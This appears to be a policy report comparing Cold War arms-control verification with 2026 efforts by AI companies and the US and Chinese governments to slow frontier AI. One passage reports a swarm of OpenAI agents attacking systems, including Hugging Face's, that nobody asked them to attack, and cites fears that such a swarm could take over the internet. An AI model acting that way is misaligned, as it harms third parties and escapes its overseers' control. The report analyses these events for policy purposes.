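If inspectors check only ten randomly chosen missiles a year, and a tenth of a country's missiles carry extra warheads, they have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of them within a year. If only one missile in a hundred is overloaded, the chance drops to about 10 percent, and the cheating will more likely than not go undetected for six years. But cheating on that scale would hardly change the balance between two forces of this size, and the more a side cheated, the sooner inspectors would probably catch it.

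Supporters of New START argued that it was stricter than START despite its smaller inspection quota. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes Admiral Mullen's claim that inspections per site had nearly doubled, because Russia now had 35 sites to inspect, while START had covered 70 in four countries. The claim is right only if each visit to a base with deployed weapons counts as two START inspections, because such visits combined two kinds of check. If each visit counts once, the rate rose from 0.40 to 0.51 visits per site. New START also did not keep START's permanent monitors outside the missile plant at Votkinsk, where an American inspector recalled that months could pass without a missile to inspect.

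### After New START

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty and stopped sending data, and the United States responded in kind. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that the State Department still found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits. The department's 2024 report judged that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. American analysts based this judgment on satellites and other intelligence, and without inspectors they could not be more definite.

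In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's central limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Six days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did. The American government wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China refuses to join, saying that the United States and Russia should cut their larger arsenals first.

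Either side could expand its deployed arsenal quickly. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could load up to 800 weapons onto bombers, starting within days or weeks, and 400 to 500 more warheads onto submarines over many months. Doubling the 400 warheads on its land-based missiles would take more time and work. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds of weapons to its bombers.

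The American government has taken some steps towards expanding its nuclear forces but has not announced an expansion. Congress has paid to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with New START, and has ordered a plan for putting more warheads on land-based missiles. In August 2026 two senior Pentagon officials previewed a review of nuclear strategy but did not say whether the deployed long-range force would grow, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). The review may drop the traditional requirement that American forces be able to destroy an enemy's missiles before they can be used. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) describes this change as a possible way to avoid a race in long-range weapons. But the review also favours more short-range nuclear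 weapons for limited use, so the competition may shift to those.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the United States, Russia and China have held a formal nuclear dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament.

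### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. It created no body to inspect for violations. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

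President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the ban and then expanded its own programme into the largest in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that passed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people.

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant but could not prove it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

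The secret had lasted about 15 years. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, with each year given 0.95 times the weight of the year before, restraint could survive a detection delay of at most 13 years, even when cheating brought only a modest gain. A ban that relied on defectors to reveal cheating was therefore too weak to deter a government that wanted the weapons.

Inspectors would have had a much harder job in a laboratory than at a missile base. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who ask how easily an outsider can tell a weapon from a civilian product, and how deeply the technology is embedded in civilian industry. A missile silo has one purpose and stands apart from civilian industry. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the plant around it may be full of trade secrets.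 A small sample of bacteria can also grow into a large stock within days, so a cheat doesn't need to keep a stockpile that someone might find.

States tried to add inspections, but negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Daley attributes the failure partly to ordinary political disputes, including ones over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, which the nature of the technology made harder to settle.

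### Why proof is dangerous

Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness that proves compliance can also threaten security. If one side needs more access to its rival's activities to be reassured than the rival can safely grant, no agreement is possible, even when both would prefer mutual restraint to a race.

In the 1963 negotiations on a nuclear test ban, the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on how many inspections to allow. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, and each visit was also an opportunity to spy. Daley recounts that Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required inspection.

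No measurement could have settled whether three or seven was right. Technical evidence shows how likely a given method is to catch a violation, but governments decide how much doubt they can accept. American opponents of a test ban correctly pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. Supporters replied that digging the cavity would be difficult and might itself reveal the test. Anyone who wants to block an agreement can treat every conceivable method of cheating as proof that verification is impossible.

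Negotiators can narrow the gap by finding a way to prove compliance that reveals little else. The covers on the warheads let inspectors count them while learning little about their design. But a cover can also hide other things. A START document published by the U.S. Department of Defense describes extra measurements, visual checks and seals for the covers on Russia's SS-25 missile, which let inspectors confirm that a cover was fitted the same way as in an earlier demonstration.

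Better monitoring technology does not always help. Daley argues that software that can spot a violation in a stream of data can also extract secrets from it, and from data collected years earlier. A state that expects this will share less data, which leaves its rival with more doubt and more reason to demand access. The argument is weaker for satellites, which SALT relied on without requiring access to any site. It is strongest where permitted and forbidden work happen in the same building.

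### What made past limits hold

In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study for the Washington think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth compare arms limits ranging from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. They ask whether states want a limit and whether they can keep it. States mostly weigh a weapon's military value against its horror and the instability it might cause, and fear of retaliation in kind keeps them from breaking the limit. A limit is easier to keep if it is clear, armies can obey it in practice, each side can check on the other, and few countries have to agree. Earlier agreements on similar weapons also help.

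Several failures show why practicality matters. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities until German bombers strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed. Rules requiring submarines to surface and rescue a merchant ship's crew before sinking it left the submarines vulnerable to even lightly armed ships. A ban on poison gas fired in projectiles did not cover the canisters that Germany opened at Ypres in 1915. The nuclear treaties avoided some of these difficulties because they limited what each side built in peacetime, and commanders did not have to apply them in battle.

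Whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that a violation by one side nearly always led to violations by the other. They also find that limits succeed most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. That finding needs some care, because a weapon tends to look dispensable once states have given it up. American and Soviet leaders took opposite views of biological weapons in the same decade. Long-range nuclear missiles were extremely valuable to both countries, which kept them but agreed on how many.

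Inspection is less common than the nuclear treaties might suggest. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, classified 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs both mutual trust and a strong sense of vulnerability, a combination that ended with the optimism of the post-Soviet years. Their account fits START better than SALT, which they also count as part of the age of independent inspection. SALT had no inspectors, and the two sides needed less trust because they could monitor compliance by satellite.

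### Did the treaties restrain anyone?

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has about 12,000 today. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits the American and Russian cuts to the treaties. According to the Congressional Research Service, critics of New START argued in 2010 that Russia would probably reduce its forces with or without an agreement. On this view, treaties formalize limits that the parties have already accepted. SALT I supports this view, since its freeze near existing numbers required little of either side. The Biological Weapons Convention supports it even more strongly, because the United States had already ended its biological weapons program and the Soviet Union continued its own.

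The timing of the big nuclear cuts cannot settle the matter, because the Cold War was ending while the two sides negotiated START. The end of New START is a better test. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to reopen the submarine tubes, with work to begin after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty expired. At least some in Washington wanted those tubes back and waited for the limit to end. Lavrov's promise suggests that Russia also had a use for more warheads, because otherwise it would not need to make its restraint depend on American restraint.

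New START thus seems to have kept both sides' forces somewhat smaller than they would otherwise have been, though nobody can say by how much. It also gave each side information about the other's forces that unilateral restraint could not have provided. The Federation of American Scientists expects planners on both sides to rely more on worst-case assumptions now that the data exchanges have ended.

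### What carries over to AI and robots

The chips and data centres that train frontier AI can be counted, as missiles could. A large training run needs a lot of power and equipment, which makes it easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, and governments might agree to inspections of data centres. But the same data centre can serve scientists, advertisers and spies, just as a fermenter can be used to make beer or biological weapons. SALT also shows the risk of counting the wrong thing. It fixed the number of launchers, but the number of warheads on them grew. Better algorithms can similarly get more capability from a fixed number of chips. Daley adds that models can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer when in use, with no new training run to detect.

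New START could leave spare missiles unlimited because it limited the launchers needed to fire them. General-purpose robots are as easy to count as missiles, but they have no equivalent of the launcher. A spare robot needs only a charged battery and new software.

SALT needed the agreement of only two governments. Frontier AI is also concentrated in a few companies, mostly in the United States and China, so a limit on the most capable systems would need far fewer signatures than a limit on AI in general. Lamberth and Scharre think a ban on all military AI is unworkable, partly because nobody can say exactly what counts as AI. They are more hopeful about narrow limits on weapons that armies do not yet depend on, and cite the successful bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in space. The talks on autonomous weapons are harder because some armies already rely on such weapons.

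Nuclear breakout was slow relative to the damage it could do. Loading extra warheads onto submarines takes months, and a rival with its own submarines safely at sea could still retaliate. Someone who steals or secretly trains a powerful AI model can copy it in far less time. Daley warns that inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after the model has been copied have learned of it too late to give warning.

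Parity may be the hardest condition to reproduce. SALT began once the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in land-based missiles, and each side could destroy the other no matter how many weapons either added. Neither side gave up much by accepting equal ceilings. China, with a much smaller arsenal, still rejects nuclear limits, which suggests that a country behind in AI might also reject a proposed freeze. The American position on China's arsenal has shifted a little. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, said in August 2026 that because both countries have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". A government that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage believes that one country could dominate through AI. Daley therefore proposes a more modest bargain, in which each side declares its largest training runs but neither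 has to stop training. Daley considers this most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last.

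## AI companies: the promises of 2026 to slow down

In September 2026 the heads of several frontier AI companies agreed publicly that AI development should slow down. By the end of November one of these companies, Anthropic, had postponed a training run. The nuclear treaties of the Cold War bound two governments with no authority above them. Frontier AI companies are more numerous, depend on investors and are subject to governments that could impose the same limit on all of them.

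### How companies differ from states

At least five American companies are competing to build the most capable models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). In Ivaldi and colleagues' model, identical firms can sustain collusion only if each gives enough weight to the next period's profits, and the minimum weight rises from 0.5 with two firms to 0.8 with five. Chinese developers are also competing, and American law cannot bind them.

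Investors make it even harder for AI companies to slow down. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic, in its leaked share prospectus, described a path to a value above $2 trillion and also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that falls behind may soon lose its customers and funding, whereas a state can trail in a weapon for years and survive.

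Companies also copy each other quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with so small a lead would lose it by pausing for long on its own, but it also cannot expect to benefit for long from racing ahead.

Safety practices also spread between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, after which those companies usually take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and so draws its rivals into both races.

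### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of dangerous capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It also allows OpenAI to lower its requirements if a rival releases a comparable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and must also announce the adjustment, judge that it will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause, on the reasoning that Anthropic would add little to a danger someone else had already created.

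The original prisoner's dilemma shows how such a clause changes incentives. Suppose company A has the clause, B is its rival, and restraint means keeping costly safeguards. If A promised to keep its safeguards unconditionally, B could drop its own and get 5 in every period instead of 3. With the clause, B gets 5 only until A responds. If A responds after one period by matching B completely, the earlier threshold applies, and B does better to keep its safeguards if *d*, the weight it gives to the next period, is at least 0.5. The clause also protects A, which would otherwise keep getting 0 while B went without safeguards.

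But OpenAI has promised to stay more protective than its rival, so its response would be weaker than this. If B still gets 2 per period after A relaxes its safeguards, the threshold for *d* rises to (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or 0.67. If B gets more than 3, the clause does not deter B.

The clause works less well when there are many companies. If a company has five rivals, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its safeguards, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will drop them. One careless developer is enough to release every company that has the clause from its promise, and those companies then need only be slightly more careful than the least careful one.

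The condition about overall risk is the hardest to apply. A second unsafe system may add almost nothing to the danger from the first, as in the earlier example where joint racing stayed stable however high the risk. But if each unsafe system is another chance for an accident, the condition should stop OpenAI from relaxing its safeguards. OpenAI makes this judgement itself, while it is falling behind a rival.

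### From a conditional offer to a public promise

By June 2026 Anthropic had said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. As long as nobody could verify a pause, this did not oblige Anthropic to slow down. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company's reason for not pausing alone, that doing so "would change who the front-runner is" without starting a wider deliberation. OpenAI soon proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*.

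OpenAI held back first, pausing some model work in August after finding that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to carry on, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Within a month Amodei had changed position. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gives two reasons. The first is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Amodei thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

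The essay appeared on Saturday 12 September. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of three rival developers had endorsed it within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right." OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed on the need to "pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

Their agreement was vaguer than the headlines suggested, since nobody specified how fast development should go. Amodei's "pacing" means taking enough time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, not halting training. Altman expected progress to remain rapid, though slower than it could be.

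Amodei's plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, but did so regardless of what its rivals chose. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Anthropic's evaluators were to have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Amodei also set a limit on the second step, arguing that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

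Meta's Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Berkowitz saw no similar change of position in China. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors.

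### Why an agreement to pause may be illegal

American antitrust law makes Amodei's second step risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause could fall into this category, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

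A safety justification might not protect an agreement to slow down from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, but a company's lawyers must also consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

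Felstead compares several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is little legal risk but also little assurance that the others will stop. A formal agreement gives more assurance but carries the most legal risk, because the commitments, notifications and penalties that make it work are also evidence of collusion. In an intermediate version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses.

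In autumn 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced access for staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR now works inside both companies, but it cannot order either to pause, and both can redact some of what it publishes.

Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Both positions make sense, because a company can slow down or hire evaluators without an agreement, but a promise that depends on a rival's actions is legally riskier. Less help is available in Europe, where, Constantin notes, the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and its only informal protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

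### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the other three layers.

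Meta joined the Accord after opposing a coordinated slowdown, but the Accord's four layers cover oversight, not speed. The Accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. A president's approval gives such meetings limited legal protection, because state attorneys general can bring antitrust cases even if federal prosecutors decline to.

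The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The signers promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a signer could keep every promise without slowing down. The alerts could still help rivals agree on how dangerous their systems are.

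### Anthropic delays a training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build later ones. Its researchers can keep working with older models in the meantime.

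Anthropic said it would require a higher standard before training its next generation of models. It wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company moved more than 100 technical staff from teams developing more capable models to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

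*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. In the same passage, he says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic's lead really shrank by six weeks, the company would lose 12 to 23 percent of that margin.

The six-week delay may postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. A complete halt to progress everywhere would postpone it by the full 42 days. If progress continued at 95 percent of its usual rate, for example, the postponement would be about 2 days.

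The six-week delay probably won't stop most progress, because it covers only one stage of Anthropic's work and no research elsewhere. Anthropic's staff can still test ideas on smaller models and use them when the large run begins. A rival may also reach a dangerous capability first, in which case the delay would hardly change the date. The delay may therefore be a real commercial sacrifice for Anthropic and still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

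### A first move or a cheap gesture?

Anthropic's delay can be read as a first step that makes restraint easier for others. In a stag hunt, visible restraint gives rivals better grounds for confidence than an essay does. Jervis's advice to break a large bargain into small steps also supports starting modestly, because the first mover risks little if nobody follows. The promise about evaluators shows that companies can match each other quickly, since OpenAI made the same commitment within hours and announced its evaluators two months later.

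Sceptics doubt Anthropic's motives because it benefits so much from the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial incentives encourage recklessness, but notes that Anthropic is winning and objects to letting the industry police itself. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, suggests that Amodei is seeking rules that would entrench Anthropic. Anthropic partly answered Sacks's dare with the November delay, since it did not wait for a law.

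Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of the delay. The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost much, but a single morning's trading is weak evidence because they may also have valued a lower risk of accidents or regulation.

Some critics say that the delay is a minor sacrifice and also that it helps less careful firms gain on Anthropic. Rivals would gain almost nothing from a setback of only a few days. They would gain more if Anthropic lost six weeks of its commercial lead, but that would be a substantial sacrifice. Both complaints can be true only if Anthropic loses customers to less careful companies while the technology advances at nearly the same speed. A separate worry, raised by Carl Shulman's argument about early pauses, is that companies may use up their willingness to stop before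 stopping does much good.

Later events would help to show whether the delay is an opening move or a gesture. If it is an opening move, other companies should postpone comparable work, and evaluators should be able to confirm that they did. A similar delay at OpenAI or Google would be stronger evidence than another endorsement. The delay would also look much less like publicity if, in January, Anthropic published the standard it had set and kept waiting because the model fell short, even after a rival released something better. It would look more like a gesture if training began on schedule with no account of what had improved, or if the 100 staff returned to their old teams.

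The date of Anthropic's next release would not be enough to show whether the company had slowed down. The company could make up a six-week delay by spending more on computing, and a release could be late for ordinary technical reasons. Evaluators with access to its plans and computing records could tell whether it had slowed down, but others would learn this only if the evaluators were allowed to publish their findings.

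### What a law would add

Amodei's November essay proposes a federal law with at least five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is less than a quarter of that. A company that expects its rivals to carry on has reason to choose a shorter wait than it would accept under a rule that bound everyone, so the gap alone does not show bad faith.

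A law could also bind companies that refuse to slow down voluntarily. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a fine can replace the threat to resume racing. A fine of more than 2 would reduce the payoff for racing alone from 5 to below the 3 for joint restraint. If the other company races, a fine of more than 1 is enough, because joint racing would then yield less than the 0 for holding back alone. A fine of more than 2 therefore makes restraint the better choice whatever the other company does, so neither company has to trust the other. If regulators catch only some violations, the fine must be larger. For example, it must exceed 4 if they catch half.

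Such a law would also largely remove the antitrust problem. Felstead explains that companies obeying a legal duty to stop are not conspiring with each other. A less ambitious option, which would not compel anyone to pause, is for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance on when courts should weigh the benefits of a safety agreement instead of condemning it automatically. The two agencies have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors.

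The worry about regulatory capture applies to some of Amodei's proposals more than others. Large companies can afford audits and evaluators more easily than small ones, but a waiting period for new frontier models would mainly affect the leaders, including Anthropic. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and says complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

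Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further by forcing a pause and banning the most advanced AI. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. American law cannot bind Chinese developers, so his plan combines domestic limits with chip export controls and talks with Beijing. In September, Beijing agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

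## The United States and China: talks and threats in 2026

Restraint that covers both American and Chinese companies depends on the two governments. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to a dialogue and a hotline, but not to any binding limit on what either country may build.

### Three summits

Before the September summit in Washington, each government wanted to lead in AI but worried about its dangers. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York the weekend before the summit. American officials proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national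 security. Former officials argued in July that talks would also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs. According to the Chinese summary, the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse of AI, and AI must stay under human control.

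| Meeting in 2026 | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to start new talks on AI safety |
| Washington, 23–25 September | A regular dialogue, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and faster work on military crisis communications |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Minimum guardrails", left undefined, and human involvement in major military decisions |
| Miami, mid-December | Not yet held |

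The two governments used different names for the dialogue they agreed to in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council on an "AI Dialogue". Super intelligence is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue covers more than systems that far surpass humans. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the new name. The Chinese text did not use it.

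Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, but CBS News reported no major breakthroughs (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Lonergan points out that the agreement has no means of verification or enforcement and does not restrain either country's AI development.

It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. China's commerce ministry counted a session during the September trade talks as the dialogue's first, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 11 November The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported plans for a dialogue in Shenzhen, where the two sides would share testing methods and create the alert channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due on 17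 November. It added that public statements did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Trump and Xi discussed AI two days later, but neither Trump nor Bessent is reported to have mentioned a separate session of the dialogue.

The presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen, according to Ng (*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", BigGo Finance reported (*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Xinhua announced that the two sides would draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

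Bessent announced the most specific result, saying the presidents had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In 2024 the two countries had affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers more decisions but is vaguer. Bessent did not say which operations are major, or whether an officer who approves a machine's plan without reading it counts as involved.

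A global agreement looks even more distant. Trump rejected global AI regulation on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Four days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

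China has long said that the UN should have the central role, and its foreign ministry repeated this in September (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). China gives up little by supporting a UN framework while the United States opposes one, so its support is weak evidence that it would admit inspectors.

### How far apart the two countries are

The research group Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity but lacks chips, because Huawei makes far fewer than the American company Nvidia. Huawei's best chips also use more energy for the same work.

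Two sites are not enough to compare the two countries' computing capacity, because China may spread its computing over more sites and Chinese companies also rent capacity in data centres abroad. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its restrictions on chip sales and these rentals. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making its own chips.

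The gap in models is much smaller. Amodei puts it at 6 to 12 months, although by Horinger's 7 percent figure, China would have about a fourteenth as much compute as the United States. To reach the current American level with that compute, China would need better methods that halve the compute required for a given capability almost four times. If each halving took four months, this would take about 15 months. A shorter lag would suggest that methods are improving faster, that Chinese developers are learning from American models, or that they have more compute than Horinger's figure implies.

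The United States also signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine partner countries in November, and China's foreign ministry responded by objecting to closed and exclusive groups, according to *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (Zeng, 2026).

### Why each side might refuse a deal

A small example shows how both countries could prefer some agreement to a race and still reject the agreements on offer. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 1 in total and the winner of a race takes them all. The leader has a 75 percent chance of winning and the follower 25 percent. The danger of racing also lowers each side's expected payoff by 0.1.

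| Outcome | Worth to the leader | Worth to the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Pause that leaves the follower second for good, with no share | 1 | 0 |
| Pause that lets the follower catch up, then equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lasting deal that gives the follower a quarter | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The follower would rather race than accept second place with nothing, and the leader would rather race than let the follower catch up. Both prefer the last deal to racing, but each has reason to doubt that it would hold. A leader that stayed ahead could stop sharing, and a follower that used the pause to catch up could demand half. Each side must keep enough power to make the other go on complying, as with the technology sharing that Stafford and Trager propose.

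Agreement is easier when racing is more dangerous. If the harm from racing rises from 0.1 to 0.25 for each side, a race is worth 0.5 to the leader and 0 to the follower. Each side then does at least as well under the pause that favours its rival as it would in a race. The two governments would still have to agree that the danger was that high.

### Hotlines and other confidence-building measures

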